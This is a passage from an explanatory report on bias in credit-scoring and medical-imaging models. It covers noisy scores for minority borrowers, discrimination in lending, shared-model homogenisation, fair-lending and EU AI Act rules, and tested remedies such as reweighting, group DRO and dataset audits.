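| New model, trained separately for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.888 | 0.814 |
| New model, with both groups given equal weight | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.888 | 0.812 |

Giving both groups equal weight in training did little to narrow the accuracy gap, which suggests that minority applicants' small share of the data was not the main cause. Training a separate model for each group also made little difference, so the gap probably did not arise because the same late payment meant different things in different groups. The new models ranked minority applicants more accurately than the commercial score ranked other applicants, but they improved the results for other applicants almost as much.

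The contents of the files explained more. AUROC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants' files into nine types by whether the file was thin, whether it included a mortgage and how serious any past default was. Differences in the mix of types accounted for 46% of the gap between minority and other applicants, and 53% of the gap by income.

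Thin files are only part of that explanation. By the study's definition, about 43% of minority applicants and 30% of others had thin files. The groups differed more in past defaults of 90 days or more, which also make the score less accurate. Among minority applicants, 53% had such a default, compared with 32% of others. Thin files with no past default were about equally common in the two groups. Thin files mattered more for low-income applicants, since 69% of them had one, compared with 33% of people with higher incomes.

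The rest of the gap was largest among people who had never defaulted. Some of them may have missed payments to lenders that do not report to the main bureaus. Blattner and Nelson tested this by adding records of payday loans, which are small, expensive and often absent from the main bureaus' files, but the gap did not shrink. Another possibility is that low-income and minority workers have less stable earnings, which would make a first default harder for anyone to predict. In Chen, Johansson and Sontag's terms, such errors would be noise, which only new information about each borrower could reduce.

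### Why a noisy score keeps good borrowers below the cut-off

When a lender has little information about a person, its best estimate is close to the average for similar people. An invented example shows how this affects good borrowers. In each of two groups, applicants' true creditworthiness follows a bell curve with an average of 640 points and a standard deviation of 60. Scores measure it with random error, which has a standard deviation of 30 points in group A and 60 in group B.

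The best estimate is a weighted average of the group's mean and the person's score. The weight on the score is

60² / (60² + error²)

or 0.8 in group A and 0.5 in group B. An applicant with a score of 720 therefore has an estimated creditworthiness of 640 + 0.8 × 80 = 704 in A, but 640 + 0.5 × 80 = 680 in B. If the lender requires an estimate of at least 700, it approves the first applicant and refuses the second.

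Groups A and B are equally creditworthy, but an applicant needs a score of 715 to pass in A and 760 in B. Someone whose true creditworthiness is 720 has a 57% chance of approval in A and a 25% chance in B. In each group, 16% of people meet the lender's own standard for a loan, but the lender approves 13% of A and 8% of B. This can happen without anyone being prejudiced.

Noisy credit data can also help weak borrowers. It pulls estimates of creditworthiness towards the group's average, so if a lender's cutoff is below that average, the lender approves some applicants it should have rejected. The harm to good borrowers is therefore greatest where lenders reject most applicants.

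Blattner and Nelson built a larger model of this kind for the US mortgage market. To estimate how often borderline applicants would default, they used the timing of examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages banks to lend in poorer areas. Banks lend more freely in those areas just before an examination. For example, if a bank makes ten extra loans at that time and has three extra defaults, the default rate among borderline applicants is about 30%. They estimated rates of 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others, so there was no sign that lenders held minority applicants to a stricter standard.

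The researchers estimated that the standard deviation of the errors in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. They then calculated what would happen if the scores were equally precise for both groups.

| Approval rate | Minority | Non-minority | Low-income | Higher-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current scores | 37.4% | 54.5% | 35.7% | 53.5% |
| Equally precise scores | 45.4% | 54.5% | 36.5% | 53.5% |

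Better scores would close almost half of the approval gap for minority applicants, but less than one point of the 18-point gap for low-income applicants. The paper's abstract says that the gap would shrink by about half for "disadvantaged groups", but this is true only for minority applicants. For low-income applicants, the estimated error was only about 1.2 times as large as for others, and better scores would mainly reduce mistaken approvals. The error estimate is also less reliable for this group, because examinations had a weaker effect on lending to low-income people.

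These figures depend on the simplifying assumptions that lenders know how unreliable each group's scores are, compete perfectly and don't adjust interest rates for risk. Lenders can't legally use an applicant's race, though they can see that a file is thin. In addition, the estimates of repayment by borderline applicants came only from people refinancing an existing mortgage.

Blattner and Nelson also calculated what would happen if lenders used only the credit score and ignored other information, such as the size of the loan compared with the value of the home. The rate of mistaken rejections rose from 9.7% to 14.0% for minority applicants and from 6.2% to 12.6% for low-income ones. A lender that automates its decisions by relying on the score alone could therefore make the problem worse.

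Refusals can also keep a credit file thin, because a person who can't get a loan can't build a record of repaying one. Similarly, a hospital has no record of heart attacks in patients it never tested. As one remedy, Blattner suggests in an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business that lenders approve some people with fairly low scores and see who repays. Some online lenders already do this, accepting losses on bad loans in exchange for the information.

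### Who gains from better models

Albanesi and Vamossy are more optimistic about new models. They trained one on the credit files of a million US households, using the same kind of information as conventional scores, and compared it with a widely used score. With their model, AUROC rose from 0.802 to 0.881 for people in areas where most residents were Black or Hispanic, and from 0.864 to 0.910 for everyone else, so the gap roughly halved. The gap between the poorest fifth of people and the rest fell from 0.132 to 0.053.

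The new model also separated borrowers whom the old score had grouped together. It moved 22% of "subprime" borrowers, those with scores from 500 to 600, up to the next category. About 17% of those it moved later defaulted, compared with 48% of those it left in the subprime group. Subprime applicants are about half as likely as "prime" applicants to get a credit card, so a mistaken classification can keep someone from getting one.

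The two studies partly agree, although Albanesi and Vamossy present their results as contradicting Blattner and Nelson's. In both, a new model ranked disadvantaged groups much more accurately than a commercial score did, but the studies differ on how much of the gap remained. Blattner and Nelson studied mortgage applicants, while Albanesi and Vamossy included people who had never applied for a mortgage, many of them with thin files. A commercial score may also have to follow rules that a research model can ignore, such as never penalising someone for behaviour that customers would consider responsible.

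A more accurate model can give some groups worse scores. Suppose a simple model gives everyone with a certain kind of file a 10% risk of default. A more flexible model correctly separates them into two equal halves, one with a 5% risk and the other with a 15% risk. If the riskier half includes 40% of group A and 60% of an equally large group B, A's average predicted risk falls to 9% and B's rises to 11%. The predictions have improved, but a lender that refuses anyone above 12% will now turn away more of B than of A.

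*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning models for predicting defaults on US mortgages. It found that about 65% of white and Asian borrowers would get a lower predicted risk from the machine-learning models than from the traditional ones, compared with about half of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

Albanesi and Vamossy's model ranked people in mostly Black and Hispanic areas about one percentile higher than the conventional score did, relative to everyone else. But among people with mortgages, whose race was recorded individually, it ranked Black and Hispanic borrowers about one percentile lower than the conventional score did, relative to others. The researchers attribute this to having a mortgage, which raises a conventional score more than it raises their model's ranking. Whether minority borrowers gain therefore depends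 on which borrowers a study includes and which conventional score it uses for comparison.

Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people, so they did not have to guess anyone's race. In 2020, the average VantageScore was 719 for white people and 621 for Black people. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black borrowers and 47% of white borrowers fell seriously behind on a debt within four years. Yet among people who did not fall behind, Black borrowers' scores had been 71 points lower on average than white borrowers'.

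The scores thus understated Black borrowers' risk by one measure but treated reliable Black borrowers worse by another, the same conflict as in the COMPAS dispute. Blattner and Nelson show with simulations that noise alone can make the same score correspond to different levels of risk in different groups. If one group is less creditworthy on average, a fairly high score in that group is more likely to result from an error in the borrower's favor. A more accurate score would remove some of these errors, but Bakker and colleagues conclude that it could also widen the gap between Black and white borrowers' average scores.

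Bakker and colleagues argue that only reducing the repayment gap itself would solve both problems. By age 25, 69% of Black adults and 31% of white adults had a payment at least 90 days late on their credit files. More than a decade of income records explained only 30% of the racial gap in repayment. Bakker and colleagues also suggest that some people have thin files because they missed payments early in adulthood and then struggled to get credit, which complicates the explanation for such files.

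### New data and new proxies

Bank-account records could give a lender more information about people who have never borrowed. Someone with an empty credit file may have received a steady salary and paid rent on time for ten years, and these cash-flow data would show it. Blattner and Nelson's results suggest that lenders need this kind of added information about each person. But the payday-loan records Blattner and Nelson tried were also new information and did not narrow the gap, so a lender would need to test whether a new source helps the people it is meant to help.

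A detailed list of purchases and payments can also reveal a person's religion, sex or country of origin. Fuster and colleagues distinguish two ways a more powerful model can change who gets credit. It can find more complicated relationships between finances and default, or it can reconstruct a characteristic that the lender left out, such as race. Albanesi and Vamossy report that Fuster and colleagues attributed the unequal gains mainly to the first.

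Blattner and Nelson's tests also suggest that proxies for minority status matter little in ordinary credit files. Their machine-learning models could infer minority status better than a simple model could, but even the simple model barely improved when trained separately for each group. Bank transactions, web browsing or the name of a person's university may be much stronger proxies.

Automation might still reduce discrimination if loan officers are the source of it. In *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) compared interest rates on US mortgages that government-backed companies or the Federal Housing Administration guaranteed against default. Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly more than other borrowers of equivalent risk, at a total cost of more than $450 million a year.

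For mortgages backed by the government-sponsored companies, the price gap was about the same at online ("fintech") lenders as at other lenders. For FHA mortgages, it was smaller at online lenders, both in 2009–2015 and among people refinancing in 2018–2019. Online applications therefore did not reliably remove the gap. A lender could, for example, use software to charge more to people who are less likely to shop around, without using their race or predicting their risk.

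In a 2019 working paper, Bartlett and colleagues estimated that discrimination led lenders to reject between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015, but they found no discrimination in approvals by online lenders. They also estimated that minority borrowers paid an average of 0.079 percentage points more interest on a first mortgage, or about $158 a year on a $200,000 loan. An audit needs to cover both approvals and pricing, because a lender can approve applicants fairly and still charge some groups more.

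### When every lender makes the same mistake

A mistaken refusal does less damage if the next lender approves the loan. Suppose five lenders each refuse 10% of the people who would repay. If their mistakes are independent, all five will refuse only one such person in 100,000. If they all use the same score and cut-off, all five will refuse the same one in ten. An audit of any single lender would find the same error rate in both cases.

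In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) propose that decision-makers who share components, such as training data or a model, will tend to fail the same people, a pattern they call outcome homogenisation. In experiments on standard fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably had this effect. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups, so comparing average results by race could miss much of it. Results were mixed when systems shared a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, and depended on how it was adapted.

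These experiments did not involve real lenders, who may combine the same score with different information and choose different cut-offs. But the concern is realistic because US lenders share sources of credit data. Two lenders that build their models separately can still make the same mistake if both models learn from the same bureau's records, and an error in a person's file can affect every application they make. Landlords, insurers and employers also use credit scores, so the consequences can extend beyond loans.

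A model shared by many lenders may be more accurate than the different ones it replaces, which would reduce the total number of mistakes but concentrate them on fewer people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows that sharing a model carries risks even if no unexpected event makes it fail. When lenders judge applicants independently, one can notice a good borrower whom another has missed.

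### The law on credit models

The main US law on lending discrimination is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. It prohibits disparate treatment, such as charging someone more because of their race. For decades, regulators also applied it to disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that does not mention race disproportionately harms one group without a sufficient business reason. Disparate impact is especially important for models that use proxies for race.

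In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reversed that position. Its amendments to Regulation B, which implements the act, delete the "effects test", the regulation's term for disparate impact. They took effect on July 21, according to congress.wiki's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that the bureau had never before held that the act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The bureau received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged.

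The rule is part of a wider reduction in federal supervision of fair lending, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues that the rule "guts CFPB fair lending enforcement" (*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*). The rule also restricts special-purpose credit programmes, which offer loans to groups that have had little access to them. These programmes could have helped such groups build the repayment records they lack.

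Courts may not accept the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. States can also enforce their own laws. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest Operations over its use of AI models to assess applications (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

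The attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to reduce the risk of harm to Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. According to Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, one allegation concerned the cohort default rate, the share of a college's former students who default on their loans. A model that uses this rate scores applicants partly on how other students at their college repaid. Because American colleges differ greatly in racial makeup, the rate can also act as a proxy for race.

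Not all of the alleged problems came from a model. According to the allegations in Orrick's *Massachusetts attorney general settles with student lender for $2.5M* (2025), Earnest also had a "Knock-Out Rule" that automatically rejected applicants because of their immigration status, and its staff made arbitrary assessments. The case relied on the state's consumer protection law, which the CFPB's later rule does not change. It ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The settlement requires Earnest to maintain a detailed system for overseeing its models, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025).

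The European Union's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud, and so subjects them to rules on data quality. EU data protection law also limits fully automated decisions. In 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A credit bureau therefore can't avoid those limits just by leaving the final decision to a bank.

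## Trials of remedies

Trying a remedy can also test an explanation for a performance gap. If giving a group more weight in training closes the gap, the group's small share of the data was probably part of the cause. If the gap stays, as it did in Blattner and Nelson's credit models, the cause is probably something else. The inference isn't certain, because one remedy can correct several problems. A remedy can also shrink a gap by making the model worse for the group that did better, so a useful trial reports each group's results as well as the difference between them.

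### Giving small groups more weight

Suppose a training set has 900 examples from one group and 100 from another. A developer can balance it by discarding 800 of the majority's examples (subsampling) or by counting each of the minority's examples nine times (reweighting). A more complex method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the error of the group with the highest error.

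The single-number model from the theory section shows the difference. The right answer is 10 for the majority, which supplies 90% of the data, and averages 20 for the minority. Suppose the minority's answers now vary around that average, which adds 20 to the group's average squared error whatever the model predicts.

| What training minimises | Best prediction | Majority's squared error | Minority's squared error |
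|---|---|---|---|
| Average error over all examples | 11 | 1 | 101 |
| Average error, with equal weight for each group | 15 | 25 | 45 |
| Error of the worse-off group | 16 | 36 | 36 |

Group DRO reaches the result in the last row in small steps. It starts by weighting the groups equally. At each step it measures every group's error, multiplies that group's weight by a number that grows exponentially with the error, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. It then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted error. At a prediction of 15 the minority has the larger error, so its weight rises. When the weight reaches 0.6, the best prediction is 16, the two errors are equal and the weights stop changing.

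Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with higher training error, fails on large neural networks without other changes. Such a network can fit its training data perfectly, so every group's training error is close to zero and reweighting the groups has little effect. The network still makes mistakes on new examples from some groups. The researchers therefore stopped training early or added a strong penalty on large parameters, so that the network could no longer fit every example. With either change, group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points in one language task and two image tasks, and average accuracy stayed high.

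Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, noticed that the standard tests for specialised methods of improving worst-group accuracy contain very unbalanced groups. Two much simpler methods, subsampling and reweighting, matched the best specialised ones on these tests, trained faster and added no settings to tune. This suggests that imbalance caused much of the problem in those tests, but the results provide little evidence about data with other defects.

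Idrissi and colleagues also found that knowing people's groups mattered more for choosing between finished models than for training them. A developer who knows the group of only a few hundred people may therefore do best to keep their data for testing.

### Collecting or generating more examples

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called AEquity for judging whether more data would help before a developer pays for them. The method trains a small network to compress and reconstruct a sample of each group's data, and estimates from the learning curve how hard the group is to learn. Developers can use the results to choose between collecting more data from both groups, collecting more from one of them, and changing the label.

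Researchers tested AEquity on the hospital records that Obermeyer and colleagues had studied, and the results supported the same correction that Obermeyer's team had made. Black and white patients with high predicted costs differed significantly on the measure, but those with many predicted chronic illnesses did not. The researchers used only 1,024 patients, but they already knew which label was biased.

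The researchers then used the measure to choose 30,000 chest X-rays for training. They report that the gap in AUROC between Black and white patients fell by between 29% and 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis, though the underlying scores are less impressive.

| Diagnosis and type of model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly collapsed lung (atelectasis), ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
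| Enlarged heart, ResNet-50 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Consolidation, ResNet-50 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Consolidation, vision transformer | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax), vision transformer | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

For atelectasis, the model improved by five points for Black patients and got no worse for white patients. The gap between the groups shrank by 96.5% for enlarged hearts, but it was only about one point to begin with. It shrank by 29% for consolidation (fluid or other material filling part of the lung), but the model got worse for both groups.

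The vision transformer, a newer and more accurate kind of network, had its largest gaps for pneumothorax and consolidation, and selecting the data differently barely changed them. A shortage of examples from Black patients was therefore probably not the main cause, although an effect might appear only with a much larger dataset.

Ktena and colleagues (2023), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, trained image generators on medical pictures and used them to fill gaps in the data with extra examples for particular conditions and groups. They found that adding these to the real images made classifiers fairer.

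An image generator has no information about a group that was missing from its training images. If synthetic images help a classifier, it had probably been making poor use of the real ones. Synthetic images also can't correct biased labels. If doctors recorded some ill women as healthy, a generator trained on those records will produce some images of ill women when prompted for healthy ones. Gulamali and colleagues add that models can deteriorate when developers train them repeatedly on generated data, so synthetic images don't replace careful data collection.

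### Removing information about the group

Deleting the column that records race or sex usually does little to reduce bias, because proxies remain. Ceccon and colleagues tested the effect of also deleting the strongest proxy. This greatly reduced the differences in predictions between married and unmarried people in the income data, where the other features revealed almost perfectly who was married. It made almost no difference in the employment data, where the features revealed race only weakly.

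The result agrees with the theory that strong proxies let a model apply different rules to different groups, but it doesn't show that the new predictions were better. Married people in the income data were far more likely to have high incomes, so a model that can't infer marital status may make more equal but less accurate predictions.

Developers can't remove a patient's group from an image by deleting a column, as they can with tabular data, so they use adversarial training. One network is trained to detect disease, and a second is trained to predict the patient's group from the first network's representation of the image. The first is also trained to make that prediction as hard as possible. A less direct method is to alter the training images. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that this made race harder to detect and improved fairness.

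Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, compared adversarial training with group DRO, resampling and ordinary training. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a Boston hospital. When models trained the ordinary way were used to detect enlarged hearts, the share of cases they missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO and adversarial training could both close this gap with little change in AUROC.

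Among models that predicted whether an X-ray was free of disease, those with more equal error rates across groups tended to have less equal calibration, with correlations between −0.45 and −0.85. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem predicts such a conflict when disease is more common in one group. A hospital that uses the predicted risks rather than a yes-or-no flag could therefore be worse off with a model that has more equal error rates.

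### Whether the gains survive at another hospital

Yang and colleagues then tested the Boston models on X-rays from other hospitals. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher one elsewhere, but small gaps between patient groups carried over less reliably. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the gaps in Boston and elsewhere were only weakly related.

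An earlier version of the study, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), shows how a gap between groups can appear when a model is used at a new hospital. A model trained at Stanford wrongly classified ill women and ill men as healthy at about the same rate there. When the same model was used in Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points. Differences in the patients, the equipment and the way each hospital recorded diagnoses could all have contributed.

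The same version also tested ways of choosing a model for use elsewhere. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, diagnosis and characteristic, picking the model whose representations contained the least information about patients' groups gave smaller gaps on average than picking the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Adversarial training also gave smaller gaps than the other methods. This may be because the link between a group and a disease differs between hospitals, so a model that relies on it would make errors where it changes.

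The evidence for this advice is weaker than it appears from the published statistics. Some of the p-values are below 10⁻⁹⁰, which no rank test on two sets of 42 results could produce. The test evidently treated random resamples of the same results as separate evidence. Yang and colleagues also warn that removing group information is wrong where the group matters medically, as sex does for breast cancer risk.

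Mottez and colleagues report that two changes together reduced a chest X-ray network's gaps in AUPRC between sexes, age groups and races, both at Stanford, where the data came from, and in Boston. They replaced the network's last layer with decision trees, each trained to correct the mistakes of the trees before it, and kept the rest of the network fixed. They also added 20,000 training images in ten rounds, each time picking those the model was least certain about.

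AUPRC depends on how common a disease is, so the error rates are easier to interpret. Among women with fluid around the lungs, the share of missed cases fell from 15.9% to 14.9% for white patients and from 15.4% to 14.3% for Black patients, but rose from 13.6% to 13.9% for Asian patients. The gap between the best and worst groups, already small, fell from 2.3 to 1.0 percentage points. The researchers had meant to choose thresholds that caught over 95% of cases, so missing about one in seven was a bigger problem than the gap.

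### Separate thresholds for each group

If a model ranks patients equally well in two groups, setting a separate threshold for each group can equalise the error rates without retraining. Lotfinia and colleagues did not try this, but their figures suggest how well it could work. Among Hispanic patients under 40, the typical model flagged 13% of clear X-rays and 50% of those with the finding. Among white patients under 40, it flagged 28% and 70%.

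If scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, lowering the threshold for Hispanic patients until the model flags 28% of their clear X-rays would raise its sensitivity for them from 50% to 71%. The two groups would then have almost identical error rates. But the model would raise 15 more false alarms for every 100 Hispanic patients with clear X-rays, so a hospital might prefer to move both thresholds to somewhere in between.

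This remedy needs a record of each patient's group and a set of correctly labelled local cases. A threshold set with biased labels can miss many more true cases, as it did in Stanley and colleagues' mammogram experiment. If the condition is more common in some groups than in others, equal error rates may require treating people with the same risk differently.

The law may not allow separate cut-offs for different groups. A US lender that set a lower cut-off for applicants of one race would probably commit disparate treatment, which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits even if the lender means to correct an error in the scores. Separate cut-offs are more acceptable in medicine, because doctors already interpret some test results differently by sex or age.

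### Equality that helps nobody

In the consolidation result, the intervention reduced bias by the usual measure, but AUROC fell by four points for both groups. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell use the term "levelling down" for achieving equality by making the better-served group, or everyone, worse off. They argue that many fairness methods permit this because they penalise only the difference between groups. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that enforcing equal error rates can worsen results for all groups.

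Whether levelling down is justified depends on what the score is used for. Removing one group's unfair advantage gives places to others when people compete for a fixed number of them, but missing more cancers in white patients' X-rays doesn't help Black patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum standard for every group instead, such as a sensitivity of at least 80%. A developer could then meet the standard only by improving results for any group below it, though this might mean accepting more false alarms.

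Levelling down can be tempting because it is sometimes the only way to equalise errors without collecting more information about each person, as Chen, Johansson and Sontag showed.

### A small racial gap, and what to compare it with

In *Bias-constrained multimodal intelligence for equitable and reliable clinical AI*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe BiasCareVL, a system they trained on 3.44 million medical samples. They used the system's estimates of its own uncertainty to limit the influence of the most common kinds of data. On a test covering 26 chest X-ray categories, they report that its average accuracy ranged from 84.9% to 86.1% across Asian, Black and white patients, an unusually small spread of 1.2 points.

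The researchers compared the system with three radiologists working without AI, whose accuracy varied by 2.7 to 2.9 points across racial groups. They did not report the racial spread of other AI systems, or of the same system without its bias controls, so the result can't show that the controls made its accuracy more even. One of the radiologists took 6.1 hours to read the whole test set, which suggests that it held only a few hundred X-rays. If so, chance could account for much of the difference between a spread of one point and one of three. Averaging over 26 categories can also hide gaps that run in opposite directions. The difference between the system and the radiologists was larger across age groups, where accuracy varied by 5.7 points for the system and 11.8 to 14.4 for the radiologists.

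*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* also compared a leading chest X-ray model with radiologists, but found consistently larger gaps between groups for the model across five datasets from several countries. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients. The study measured missed diagnoses rather than average accuracy, so its result doesn't directly conflict with the earlier one.

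### Looking facts up, or declining to answer

If language models do badly on rare topics because they can't recall the facts, giving them the facts should narrow the gap. Two earlier results support this. Models improved on rare trivia questions when Kandpal and colleagues gave them the relevant paragraph. In *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), models that could consult a database did not consistently do better on rich regions than on poor ones.

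In both tests the right information was easy to find. An ordinary search may fail more often on a rare topic, because fewer pages cover it. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of common questions and 30% of rare ones from memory, and 95% of either kind when it has the right page. If its search finds that page for 95% of common questions and 60% of rare ones, accuracy rises to about 95% on common questions and 69% on rare ones. The gap shrinks from 60 points to 26, and most of the remaining gap exists because the search finds the right page less often for rare questions. Better search can't help when the information isn't online, as with some local court rules.

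A model that declines to answer a question about a rare disease, for example, avoids misleading the user but gives them no new information. In Artificial Analysis's 2026 tests, Gemini 4 Carbon gave about 12 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Claude Opus 5.5, but also about seven fewer right ones. In the example above, a model that declined every question it would otherwise get wrong would still leave 70 of 100 rare questions unanswered, compared with ten of 100 common ones.

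Hospitals can refer a case to a specialist when a model declines to make a prediction. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* recommends referral for groups in which a model is known to fail. In one such group, mostly heavier men, a model detected only 10% of enlarged hearts. Referral protects these patients only if specialists are available and read their X-rays more accurately than the model does.

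### Finding groups that nobody labelled

The researchers found that group of men with a clustering program, not from labels assigned in advance. The program sorted similar cases together using the model's predictions and a general-purpose image model's descriptions of each X-ray. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across 15 groups found this way, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded details such as age, race and camera angle.

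The wider range is partly due to the method, because grouping cases by the model's answers always produces extremes. The worst group was mostly X-rays that the model had labeled positive, so within that group it inevitably identified nearly all the true cases (98%) and almost none of the healthy patients (2%). The second-worst group is more informative because many of its patients had pacemakers, which may have caused the model's errors.

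The researchers retrained the model with group DRO, using membership of that second group as the label. Balanced accuracy on patients with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so chance could explain the increase. The method did better in a controlled check, where the researchers added artificial marks to X-rays and the program separated every combination of marks without being given any information about them.

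G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, checks medical datasets for bias before anyone trains a model on them. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, and ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported its release in July 2026. The tool gives each recorded attribute two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability measures how well a program can infer the attribute from the image or text. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut, because a model could rely on it instead of on signs of disease.

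| Attribute in 25,331 skin-lesion images | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.86 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.89 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.11 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.17 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.42 |

Year and image size probably reveal which clinic or camera an image came from. Mathias Unberath, one of the researchers, gives an example in The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*. If a cancer clinic photographs lesions beside a ruler and a general clinic does not, a model can learn to associate rulers with cancer, and will then fail on a smartphone picture without one.

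An attribute with a low score can still cause problems. Skin colour has no utility here because it is unrelated to which lesions in this collection are malignant. A collection with almost no dark skin could get the same score, and a model trained on it might still miss cancers on dark skin. G-AUDIT also checks only recorded attributes, so it can't find a group like the patients with pacemakers unless the data include pacemaker status.

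### The European Union's rules on training data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to check the data used for high-risk systems, which include many used in medicine, policing and lending. Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also look for biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination and take steps to correct them. To do this, they may in some circumstances process sensitive data such as ethnicity, which EU law otherwise restricts.

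The Act originally set these duties to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Ceccon and colleagues object that such rules do not specify how developers should look for bias. They also argue that fairness research has overemphasised underrepresentation in training data, a central concern of laws such as the AI Act, and that label bias matters more. Gulamali and colleagues make a similar point about American and European guidance on medical AI, noting that a diverse dataset can still have a biased label. Even if the records had included a representative share of Black patients, a score trained on those records to predict costs would still have understated these patients' needs.

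Article 10 requires data to be free of errors, which could cover wrong labels, but the costs in those records were accurate. The problem was using cost as a measure of illness. The Act also requires developers to state what their data are supposed to measure, so a regulator could ask for evidence that the label measures it equally well for each group.

Ceccon and colleagues propose that developers publish a profile of each dataset with three numbers measuring representation, signs of label bias and the strength of proxies. The label-bias number compares how well a model separates positive from negative cases in each group, and can be calculated without corrected labels. When the researchers added wrong labels, it rose as expected in most tests but barely changed in the reoffending data. They acknowledge that developers may not be able to use the numbers to tell a biased record from a real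 difference between groups. To tell them apart, developers need outside evidence, such as the blood tests and diagnoses that revealed the bias in the cost score.
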